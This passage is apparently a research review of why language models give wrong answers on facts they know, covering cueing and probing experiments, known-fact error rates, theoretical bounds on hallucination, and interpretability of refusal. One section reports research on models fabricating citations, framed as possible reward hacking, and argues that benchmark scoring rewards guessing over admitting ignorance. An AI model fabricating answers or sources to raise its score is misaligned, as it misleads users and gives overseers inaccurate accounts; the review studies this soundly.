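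The best control gives the model a wrong start that is otherwise similar to the right one. Sok and colleagues paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two places or two people. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. They again used only questions where the right first token was not among the model's likely candidates. For the main comparison, they kept cases where the model had given the two tokens probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is easy to continue after any question could not favour either condition.

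The four models that Sok and colleagues tested changed their answers about as often after a right start as after a wrong one (74% and 78% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B). However, they continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%, judged by how strongly their probabilities favoured a few tokens. A wrong start may leave no sensible answer to complete, but the result for Llama-3.1 8B barely changed when the researchers kept only pairs in which both wrong starts still led to an answer of the right kind.

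That is good evidence that the models hold some information about the right answer beyond what the cue supplies. To estimate roughly how often, suppose a model recognises the right start in a share r of the questions and picks at random in the rest. It then prefers the right start in a share r + (1 − r)/2 of the questions. Setting this to 0.60 gives r = 0.20, and 0.67 gives r = 0.34. On this assumption, the models recognise the right start in a fifth to a third of these questions. Some of the errors that the cue corrects are therefore recall failures, but it would be a mistake to count them all.

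Models can also recognise the right start to an answer more easily than they can find it. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B complete an answer from each of 36 possible first characters (A to Z and 0 to 9). For 64% of the questions, at least one of the 36 answers was correct. But choosing the answer that the model rated most probable raised accuracy by only about 2 points, because the model usually assigned a higher probability to its own wrong start.

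### Comparison with sampled reasoning

Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with a method that uses no part of the gold answer. They had two Llama models reason step by step before answering, sampled 16 responses to each question, and counted an error as solved if at least one response was right. Llama-3.1 8B solved 59% of all its errors, but 77% of those that the cue had corrected. For the 70B model, the figures were 47% and 62%. The cue corrected about 60% of the errors that sampled reasoning could solve, but only 27% (8B) and 34% (70B) of the others.

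They treat one right response in 16 as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But WikiProfile's encoding tasks exclude thinking, supply the original passage and require a majority of right responses. One success in 16 is a much weaker requirement. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt would pass with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81, so random guessing among ten equally likely answers would usually be enough. A cue also helps most when there are few plausible answers, so the two methods could agree on many errors because some questions are easier to guess. Still, the comparison shows that for most of the errors the cue corrects, the model can sometimes reach the right answer without being given any part of it.

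### Scoring whole answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) supplied the complete answer and tested whether the model ranks it above wrong ones. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the gold answer if it was missing. They scored the candidates by the model's output probabilities and, separately, with a probe trained on the hidden states for other questions. They measured knowledge, K, by pairing right candidates with wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which the right one scores higher. Across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question asked which company makes the Volvo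 B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never generated the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first. Right and wrong candidates are scored the same way, so supplying the right one does not in itself reveal which it is. Its wording might, however, and "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten surface features of the answers predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did, so a high rank from a probe need not mean that the model has stored the fact.

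## How often models err on facts they know

A model's *error rate on known facts* is the share of known facts that it gets wrong. Its *known-fact share* is the share of all its errors that fall on known facts.

Suppose a model knows 900 out of 1,000 facts, gets 5% of those wrong, and gets all the unknown ones wrong. It makes 45 errors on known facts and 100 on unknown ones, so 31% of its errors are on known facts. If it knew only 500 of the facts and still got 5% of those wrong, it would make 25 errors on known facts and 500 on unknown ones. Its error rate on known facts would be the same, but the share of its errors that are on known facts would drop to about 5%.

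In general, let k be the share of questions whose answers a model knows, e its error rate on those questions, and u the share whose answers it does not know. If it gets all the unknown questions wrong, then

known-fact share = ke / (ke + u).

### Error rates on known facts

For Simhi and colleagues, e is the share of questions that a model gets wrong under a changed prompt after passing the six-answer test. In 2024, they reported rates of 4% to 24%. *HACK*, which leaves out the Snowballing prompts, reports rates of 3.7% to 13.9%.

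| Model | Dataset | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
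| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

Simhi and colleagues write in *HACK* that each model errs on an average of about 10% of the facts it knows, but the rates in their table average about 6% for Gemma, 8% for Mistral and 9% for Llama.

Excluding Snowballing, the rates on Natural Questions are roughly double those on TriviaQA, possibly because the models' answers to Natural Questions are less stable. Of the Natural Questions items that a model got right at least once in six attempts, about 13% fell into the middle group, compared with about 5% on TriviaQA. A larger share of the Natural Questions items that passed the test therefore probably passed it narrowly, and a new prompt can more easily change the answers to those items.

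Llama had the highest TriviaQA rates under the Realistic and Truthful prompts but the lowest under Snowballing. A model that is relatively sensitive to harmless changes in the prompt is not necessarily sensitive to false examples.

### From error rates to shares of errors

On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B knew 66.0% of the answers and got 5.21% of those wrong under the Realistic prompts. That makes 0.660 × 5.21% ≈ 3.4% of all questions. It did not know another 30.6%, so its known-fact share is

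3.4 / (3.4 + 30.6) ≈ 0.10.

On Natural Questions, the model knew 30.8% of the answers and got 10.59% of those wrong, which is 3.3% of all questions. It did not know 64.4% of the answers, so known facts made up 3.3 / (3.3 + 64.4) ≈ 0.05 of its errors. The model was twice as likely to get a known fact wrong on Natural Questions, but known facts made up half as large a share of its errors because there were many more facts it did not know.

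The other two models give similar results, 8% to 9% on TriviaQA and about 4% on Natural Questions. The largest known-fact share in any setting is 27%, for Mistral on TriviaQA under Snowballing.

These figures leave out the middle group of questions. If those questions were counted as known and Llama got all of them wrong under the Realistic prompts, its known-fact share would rise to 18% on TriviaQA and 11% on Natural Questions.

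Some HK- labels may also be wrong. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model can assign the right answer such a low probability that greedy decoding never produces it. Six attempts at a low temperature would usually miss it too. Relabeling these questions as known would further raise the share of errors made on known facts.

### Why the share is much higher in WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures account for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on WikiProfile. An error here is a fact that the model fails to give reliably, even with thinking. The table shows both quantities for six of their 13 models, with encoded facts counted as known.

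| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Known-fact share | Error rate on encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 13% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 34% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 48% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 72% | 19% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 87% | 11% |

As models improve, they fail on a smaller share of the facts they have encoded, but these failures make up more of their remaining errors. In the Gemma family, the 4B model fails on 67% of the facts it has encoded and the 27B model on 41%, even though the larger model has encoded more of the difficult facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same family that greater size does not necessarily improve recall. Their conclusion holds when recall failures are measured as a share of all facts, which rises slightly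 between 4B and 27B.

Model size explains part of the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's known-fact share of a tenth and GPT-5.2's 72%. Gemma 3 4B and 12B, which are smaller and larger than Llama, have shares of 34% and 48%. Simhi and colleagues did not use thinking, and without it the Gemma shares are 36% and 53%. So on WikiProfile, even models of about Llama's size have known-fact shares several times higher than Llama's tenth.

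Much of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of knowing. Simhi and colleagues label a case HK-, or ignorance, if the model gets a plain question wrong every time. WikiProfile would still count the fact as encoded if the model could complete the Wikipedia passage. Under the first definition, most of what Calderon and colleagues call recall failure would therefore count as ignorance or fall into the middle group.

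WikiProfile also defines recall more strictly, requiring the model to answer in both directions. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question was reversed, but only about 65% in both directions. Requiring both directions roughly doubles the failure rate compared with asking only in the article's order, from 17% to about 35% of encoded facts.

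The known-fact share also depends on which facts are tested. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably seen in training, while Simhi and colleagues did not select their questions this way. A dataset with fewer unknown facts has a smaller u, which raises the known-fact share even if recall is no worse.

### A test based on probabilities

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) judged whether a model knew an answer by the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. Unlike First-Token Cueing, which supplies the first token of the answer, this test measures how likely the model is to produce it unaided. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer, such as "Saint" and "St" for Saint Basil's Cathedral. They called a wrong answer a *commitment failure* if this total was at least 0.2.

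They tested nine instruction-tuned models on 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. The share rose with model size in both families, as in WikiProfile. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct it was 33% (657 of 2,018 errors), about three times the share of the base model's TriviaQA errors that were on known facts.

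Under a single prompt, a commitment failure never counts as known in the six-answer test, because the greedy answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 and one wrong answer 0.75. At temperature 0.5, it samples the right answer only 10% of the time. The five sampled answers are therefore all wrong with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If they are, the question is HK-, and if not, it falls into the middle group. Simhi and colleagues therefore count as missing, or leave out, many answers that Yeom and colleagues count as available.

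Meeting the 0.2 threshold is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because different answers can share a first token. In an example from the paper, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model answers "Adam Levine", so the probability on "Adam" may come entirely from Levine. Of the 657 commitment failures by Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, 479 began with a correct first token and then went wrong. The other 178 began with a different token, so the probability on the correct first token did not come from the answer the model gave. These 178 are stronger evidence of knowledge, but they make up only 9% of all the model's errors.

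The three tests can label the same fact differently. The table shows how each test would treat four hypothetical models asked about Bobby Paterson, the bassist of Love and Money, assuming that thinking does not change the models' answers.

| What the model does | Six-answer test | WikiProfile | First-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never names Paterson when asked, but completes the passage with his name | HK- | Recall failure | Commitment failure only if "Bobby" reaches 0.2 |
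| Always names Paterson, but cannot name his band | Known | Recall failure | No error on the bassist |
| Gets every plain question right, but names someone else after a changed opening | HK+ | Direct recall | Commitment failure only if "Bobby" reaches 0.2 after the change |
| Gives a wrong name with or without the passage, with "Bobby" at 0.25 | HK- or middle | Encoding failure | Commitment failure |

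### Choosing between two scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use facts that they give correctly in isolation. For their benchmark ScientistQA, they collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia, removed the names, and searched for pairs with very similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people and added a fact that rules out one of them. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

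In one question, the model must choose whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein is the theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten. The researchers also asked the model, in two separate conversations, whether each man had received the prize. If it got both right, they counted it as having the knowledge needed to answer the original question.

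They tested four models, each in two settings, without web search or other tools. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer than GPT-5.2.

| Model and setting | Errors | Error rate when both facts known | Known-fact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 1,089 | 34.5% | 55.1% |
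| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 309 | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 73 | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 92 | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 344 | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 | 6.3% | 53.0% |

With low thinking, Claude chose wrongly 699 times, and in 424 of those cases (60.66%) it answered both separate questions correctly. With high thinking, Claude and Gemini had almost the same error rate on questions where they knew both facts, 2.6%, but these errors made up 36% of Claude's wrong choices and 80% of Gemini's. The shares differ because Claude knew both facts for 86% of the questions and Gemini for 98%, so Gemini had very few other questions to get wrong.

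With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no setting erred on more than 3.4% of the questions, and six of the eight made no errors. The models can evidently compare two people when the prompt contains the facts. Errors also varied between models. At least one setting erred on each of 1,489 questions, but only ten questions were answered wrongly by all eight.

The separate questions are yes-or-no questions, however, so a model can pass by guessing. The deciding fact applies to only one of the two scientists, which means that one right answer is always "yes" and the other "no". A model that guessed both at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Of Claude's 699 errors with low thinking, 424 came with both separate answers right, 266 with one right and 9 with neither. If Claude guessed at random whenever it lacked a fact, the number of errors for which it really knew both would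 be

424 − 266 + 9 = 167,

or 24% of the total. This correction is probably too harsh. With high thinking, the same sum is 66 − 107 + 9, which is negative, so Claude cannot have been guessing at random there. And when Claude with low thinking got just one of the two questions right, it had usually answered "no" to both (73% of cases). If it says "no" whenever it is unsure, it passes only when it knows the fact whose answer is "yes". The true share for this setting probably lies somewhere between 24% and 61%.

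ScientistQA also counts a different kind of error from the HK+ tests. The model has to use a fact to choose between two people, and it may choose wrongly without ever misstating the fact. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that are easy to confuse, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often models err on ordinary questions. They also warn against ranking Gemini against the other models, since Gemini helped write the questions. GPT-5.2 erred about as often on other subjects, choosing wrongly on 11.4% of 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, compared with 10% to 12% on ScientistQA.

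### Long answers

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared short and long answers about the same facts. They took 600 Wikipedia topics with five facts each. They asked about every fact on its own and then about all five in one longer query. The 16 models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters.

For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of facts had the same result in the short and long answers, and that result was wrong more often than right. When the results differed, the model was usually right in the short answer and wrong in the long one. Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

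If a right short answer counts as knowledge, these figures allow a rough estimate of the share of errors in long answers that involved known facts. Long answers averaged about 41% accuracy, so about 59% of the facts in them were wrong. The short and long answers differed in correctness for about 25% of facts, and more than half of those were right only in the short answer. So between 12.5% and 25% of all facts were known but wrong in the long answer, which is roughly a fifth to two fifths of the errors in long answers.

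Grading mistakes may inflate this estimate. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the answers and agreed with a human on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its mistakes in the two formats are independent, they alone would make about 12% of facts appear to differ between formats, half of the observed mismatch.

ul Islam and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to be right after a run of right answers and more likely to be wrong after a run of wrong ones. They describe this as momentum within the response. But half of their topics came from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least viewed. A run of right answers is itself a sign of an easier topic, so accuracy would rise after such a run even if one answer had no effect on the next.

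### Right answers that graders mark wrong

Fine-tuning can make a model appear to have lost facts when it has only changed how the model answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical multiple-choice questions and then tested them on general knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on TriviaQA, which counts a response as correct only if all of it matches an accepted answer, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%.

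Chen and colleagues examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly before this training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the response. In one example, the model began correctly but then added an unrequested explanation. A minority of the responses named the wrong person or thing. Adding four worked examples to the prompt was enough to recover 90.0% of the 300 answers.

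This share does not carry over directly to HK+ errors, because Simhi and colleagues only check whether the response contains the right answer. But they also cut each response off after five tokens, so a model that began with "The correct answer to this" would be stopped before giving the answer. Their hand check of 40 errors suggests that this was uncommon in their base models.

Still, a few grading mistakes can easily distort a low error rate. Llama-3.1-8B got 5.2% of its known TriviaQA facts wrong under the Realistic prompts. If the check wrongly rejected correct answers to 1% of the known questions, almost a fifth of those HK+ errors would be spurious. The commitment failures that begin with a correct first token need the same caution, since a correct answer in an unlisted form would look like one of them.

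Grading seems to matter less for the WikiProfile result. Calderon and colleagues compared their Gemini-2.5-Pro grader with one based on GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. They also tried three ways of handling partly correct and unusable answers, and GPT-5.2's known-fact share stayed between 72% and 74%.

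## How a model produces an answer it does not have

A model that has never learned a fact could reply "I don't know", but models often invent a name or date instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. The researchers attribute such answers to what a model can learn from text and to how developers score it afterwards.

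### What a model cannot learn from its training text

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign high probability to the text in its corpus. Much of that text follows rules, such as those of spelling, which the model can apply to new cases, but birthdays follow no rule. If the corpus never gives a person's birthday, the model has no basis for preferring the right date to the 364 wrong ones. But the corpus contains many sentences in which a date follows "was born on", so the model still puts most of its probability on dates, and the date it outputs will almost certainly be wrong.

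Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound by comparing the task of generating true statements with the task of judging them. They imagine a pool of statements, half drawn from an error-free training distribution and half random plausible falsehoods. A model can serve as the judge: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Let m be the share of the pool that this judge gets wrong, |V| the number of valid statements, and err the probability that the model generates a falsehood. Then

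err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The rate at which the model generates falsehoods, err, is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, m, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. For facts the model cannot learn, m is close to one half, so err is close to 1.

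A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its δ would be large. Whenever δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's fit to its corpus, so pretraining tends to reduce δ. The bound therefore applies to well-fitted base models and does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to all others.

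To estimate how many facts a model cannot know, they use a method of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. Let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

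err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

In this argument, the errors come from birthdays that the corpus never gives. The argument uses the birthdays given once only to estimate how many are missing, so it does not imply that models fail on facts they saw once. A model that memorised every birthday it saw, even once, and guessed the rest would come close to the bound.

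With 100 million training examples and a well-calibrated model, the corrections lower the 20% to about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The same is true of yes-no questions at any N, because |E| is 1 and the second term is 2, though Kalai and colleagues give a separate bound for multiple choice. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument by Kalai and Vempala, left out prompts and the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that earlier bound also becomes uninformative when the corpus is too large relative to the number of plausible unseen statements.

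Testing the bound directly requires the training data, so researchers have instead tested whether models hallucinate more about rare things. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its details appear in training text, and found that models invented authors less often for highly cited papers, across models and disciplines. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relation between how common a medical concept is and how often a model hallucinates its code (a correlation of −0.04). It took its frequencies from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, which show how often doctors mention a condition. That may have little to do with how often the condition's numeric code appears in training text, so the result is weak evidence against the argument.

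Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that hallucinations would persist even if the corpus stated every fact, because a model has limited memory for arbitrary facts. They treat the model as a test for whether a statement is on a list of facts. Suppose it accepts every fact and also a share ε of the falsehoods. When falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, the model needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact, which is 6.6 bits for ε = 1% and 10 bits for ε = 0.1%. At 1%, it would still accept three or four wrong birthdays for each person.

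Guo and Li show that when a model has too little memory to store all the facts, it minimizes the usual training loss by giving all of them high confidence and some falsehoods the same high confidence. Forgetting some facts or being unsure about everything leads to a higher loss. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on ISBNs. These errors fit neither HK+ nor HK- well, because the model has stored enough about the right date to accept it but not enough to distinguish it from a few wrong ones.

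### Why guessing pays

When developers train a pretrained model to be a useful assistant, they could also teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give credit only for right answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Abstaining is then never the best choice, because even a poor guess might earn a point.

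Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it can expect 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones in total. If it abstains when it does not know, it gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
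| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the latter, but its own formula gives 3.)

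Guessing maximises test scores, but this does not show that the scores caused actual models to guess. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the effects of incentive and inability by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate further in models that had received this later training, but not in the three original base models.

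Naboulsi had also predicted that the later training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it did not. Naboulsi acknowledges that the trained models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. An experiment that changed the reward during training could determine whether this was the case, but Naboulsi's compared finished models.

A language model can decline to answer by generating "I don't know", which is a sequence of tokens that it can give a high probability. Experiments have found signals inside models that raise and lower that probability. These findings count against *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which rejects the incentive account entirely because it holds that a model must always produce a next token and has no internal means of withholding an answer. On that view, rewards could change only the style of what the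 model generates.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such signals with *sparse autoencoders*, small separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They compared known and unknown names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting a name as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right. For each direction, they subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names on which it was active. The most general directions were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown names for all four types. One of these, which marks unfamiliar names, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

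They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction to its hidden states made it refuse almost every time. Changing its weights so that no component could write along the unfamiliar-name direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the familiar-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player.

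Adding the unfamiliar-name direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name. Some of these layers retrieve facts about it, so the signal affects recall as well as refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which suggests that refusal training reuses an existing signal. However, the vectors they added were about twice as long as the hidden states, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

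*Contrastive Projection* (2026) illustrates how little relevant information a model may have when it invents an answer. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the hidden state after a real name contained related facts, such as alternating current for Tesla. After invented names like "Halvard Kessler", it contained only fragments of names, but the model completed the sentence confidently.

### How a familiar name can switch off refusal

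In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a question. They approximated parts of the model with *features*, units that often respond to one recognisable concept, then checked their conclusions by changing features in the original model.

Researchers tested a model with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not recognise. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it produced "Pickleball". This looks like an unassociated hallucination, a wrong answer that depends only weakly on what the model has learned about the subject. When they asked the model in its assistant role which sport he plays, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

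According to Lindsey and colleagues, the format of a conversation with an assistant is enough to activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model refuses by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his well-known name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these features for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies like "Underspecified".

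This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not have the particular fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Lindsey and colleagues found that several of the known-answer features were active, though less than for Jordan, and were suppressing the refusal. Without the refusal, a famous paper in Karpathy's field was a plausible continuation. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without intervention, but activating the same features made it invent an answer.

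Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the failure as recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. This overstates the model's ignorance of Karpathy, since its guess fits what it had learned about his field. One wrong reply also does not show that the model could not name any of his papers if asked differently, so the example may be an HK+ error.

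The interventions show that these features influence refusal, but not that they fully explain it. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

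Later work supports the distinction between recognising a name and knowing the facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models. A signal in the models' hidden states separated known from unknown real names almost perfectly (0.97 to 1.00), but a model could be familiar with a name and still be unreliable on the facts about it.

Familiarity cannot be the only influence, because models respond to equally unfamiliar names differently depending on the question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on made-up subjects using 15 relations, such as which constellation a star belongs to. Models invented answers more often when the relation was close to linear, meaning that one linear formula roughly converts any subject's hidden state into that of its answer. Such a formula gives a plausible result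 even for a subject that does not exist.

The default refusal may also exist only in some models. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten open models just before their first output token. It measured a margin, which is the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer minus the score of the most likely token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin favours answering. In one example the margin was 3.25, which makes the answer token about 26 times as probable as the abstention token.

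On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions. Components that promote answering acted in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly to shift the margin in favour of abstaining. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, refusal comes first and familiarity with the subject removes it. The two results are hard to compare because Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked context, not questions about facts the model had failed to learn.

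### Falsehoods learned from the training text

Neither account covers a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data. Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that the training data contains no errors, and mention false training text only as a further source of error. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, and so groups wrong knowledge with facts that were missing from the training data.

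But a model that repeats a learned falsehood is giving a specific answer it has learned, not guessing. This is an error despite knowledge only if the model has also learned the truth. The safeguards described above do little to prevent it. If a popular misconception has a probability of 0.95 in the model, a penalty for errors will not discourage the answer even at a threshold of 0.9. The subject is probably familiar too, so nothing triggers a refusal.

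The usual tests label such an error HK-, and Kim and colleagues would call it a confabulation if no rewording corrected it. Repeating the question can help distinguish a learned falsehood from a guess, since a learned falsehood should recur, whereas DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday changed each time. But a model can also repeat the same guess, so a recurring answer is not conclusive.

The model may have learned both a misconception and the truth. If its corpus states the misconception nine times as often as the truth, and the model's probabilities match that ratio, the six-answer test labels the question HK- in about 94% of cases, even though the model has learned the right answer.

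## How a wrong answer displaces one the model knows

A model that has learned both a misconception and the truth usually gives whichever answer it assigns the higher probability. Answers can also compete when everything the model has learned is true, because the words of a question may be associated with several people or places. Earlier text in the prompt and further training can both change which answer the model gives.

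### Competition between learned associations

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The prompt describes someone with links to Warner Bros. Records but not to the act All-Stars. Both men had links to the label, but only Clapton had links to the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model picks Clapton, possibly because the training text ties the label much more strongly to him, so mentioning it leads the model to Clapton despite the other clue.

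In this account, a *latent key* is a learned association that leads to an answer. It is a variable in a statistical description, and nobody has located it in the network. Let x be the question and z the rest of the prompt. The probability of an answer y is a sum over all possible keys k:

P(y | z, x) = Σₖ P(k | z, x) × P(y | z, x, k).

Now let r be the right answer, w the wrong one, and k_r and k_w their keys. Under certain assumptions, the odds of right against wrong are

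P(r | z, x) / P(w | z, x) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)].

Here π(k) is how common a key was in training, and P(x | k) is how strongly the training text ties the question to that key.

Suppose, for illustration, that Clapton's key is twice as common as Stewart's and that the question's wording accompanies Clapton's key three times as often as Stewart's. If nothing else matters, the odds of the right answer, Stewart, are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the model gives it with probability 1/7. The clue about the All-Stars logically rules Clapton out, but it affects these odds only through how often such wording accompanies each key. Few texts list the bands a musician was not in, so the clue may have little effect.

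The odds formula assumes that:

- only two keys have any appreciable probability;
- each key leads almost certainly to its own answer, which means that the model has the knowledge it needs;
- the rest of the prompt, z, favours neither key;
- the question's pull towards each key matches how often the two occurred together in training.

The formula cannot explain the Greenland example because of the assumption about z. In that example, the opening of the prompt changed but the question did not, so both factors in the formula stayed the same even though the answer changed. The sum over keys allows for this, since z can affect P(k | z, x), but it does not predict which openings will cause an error.

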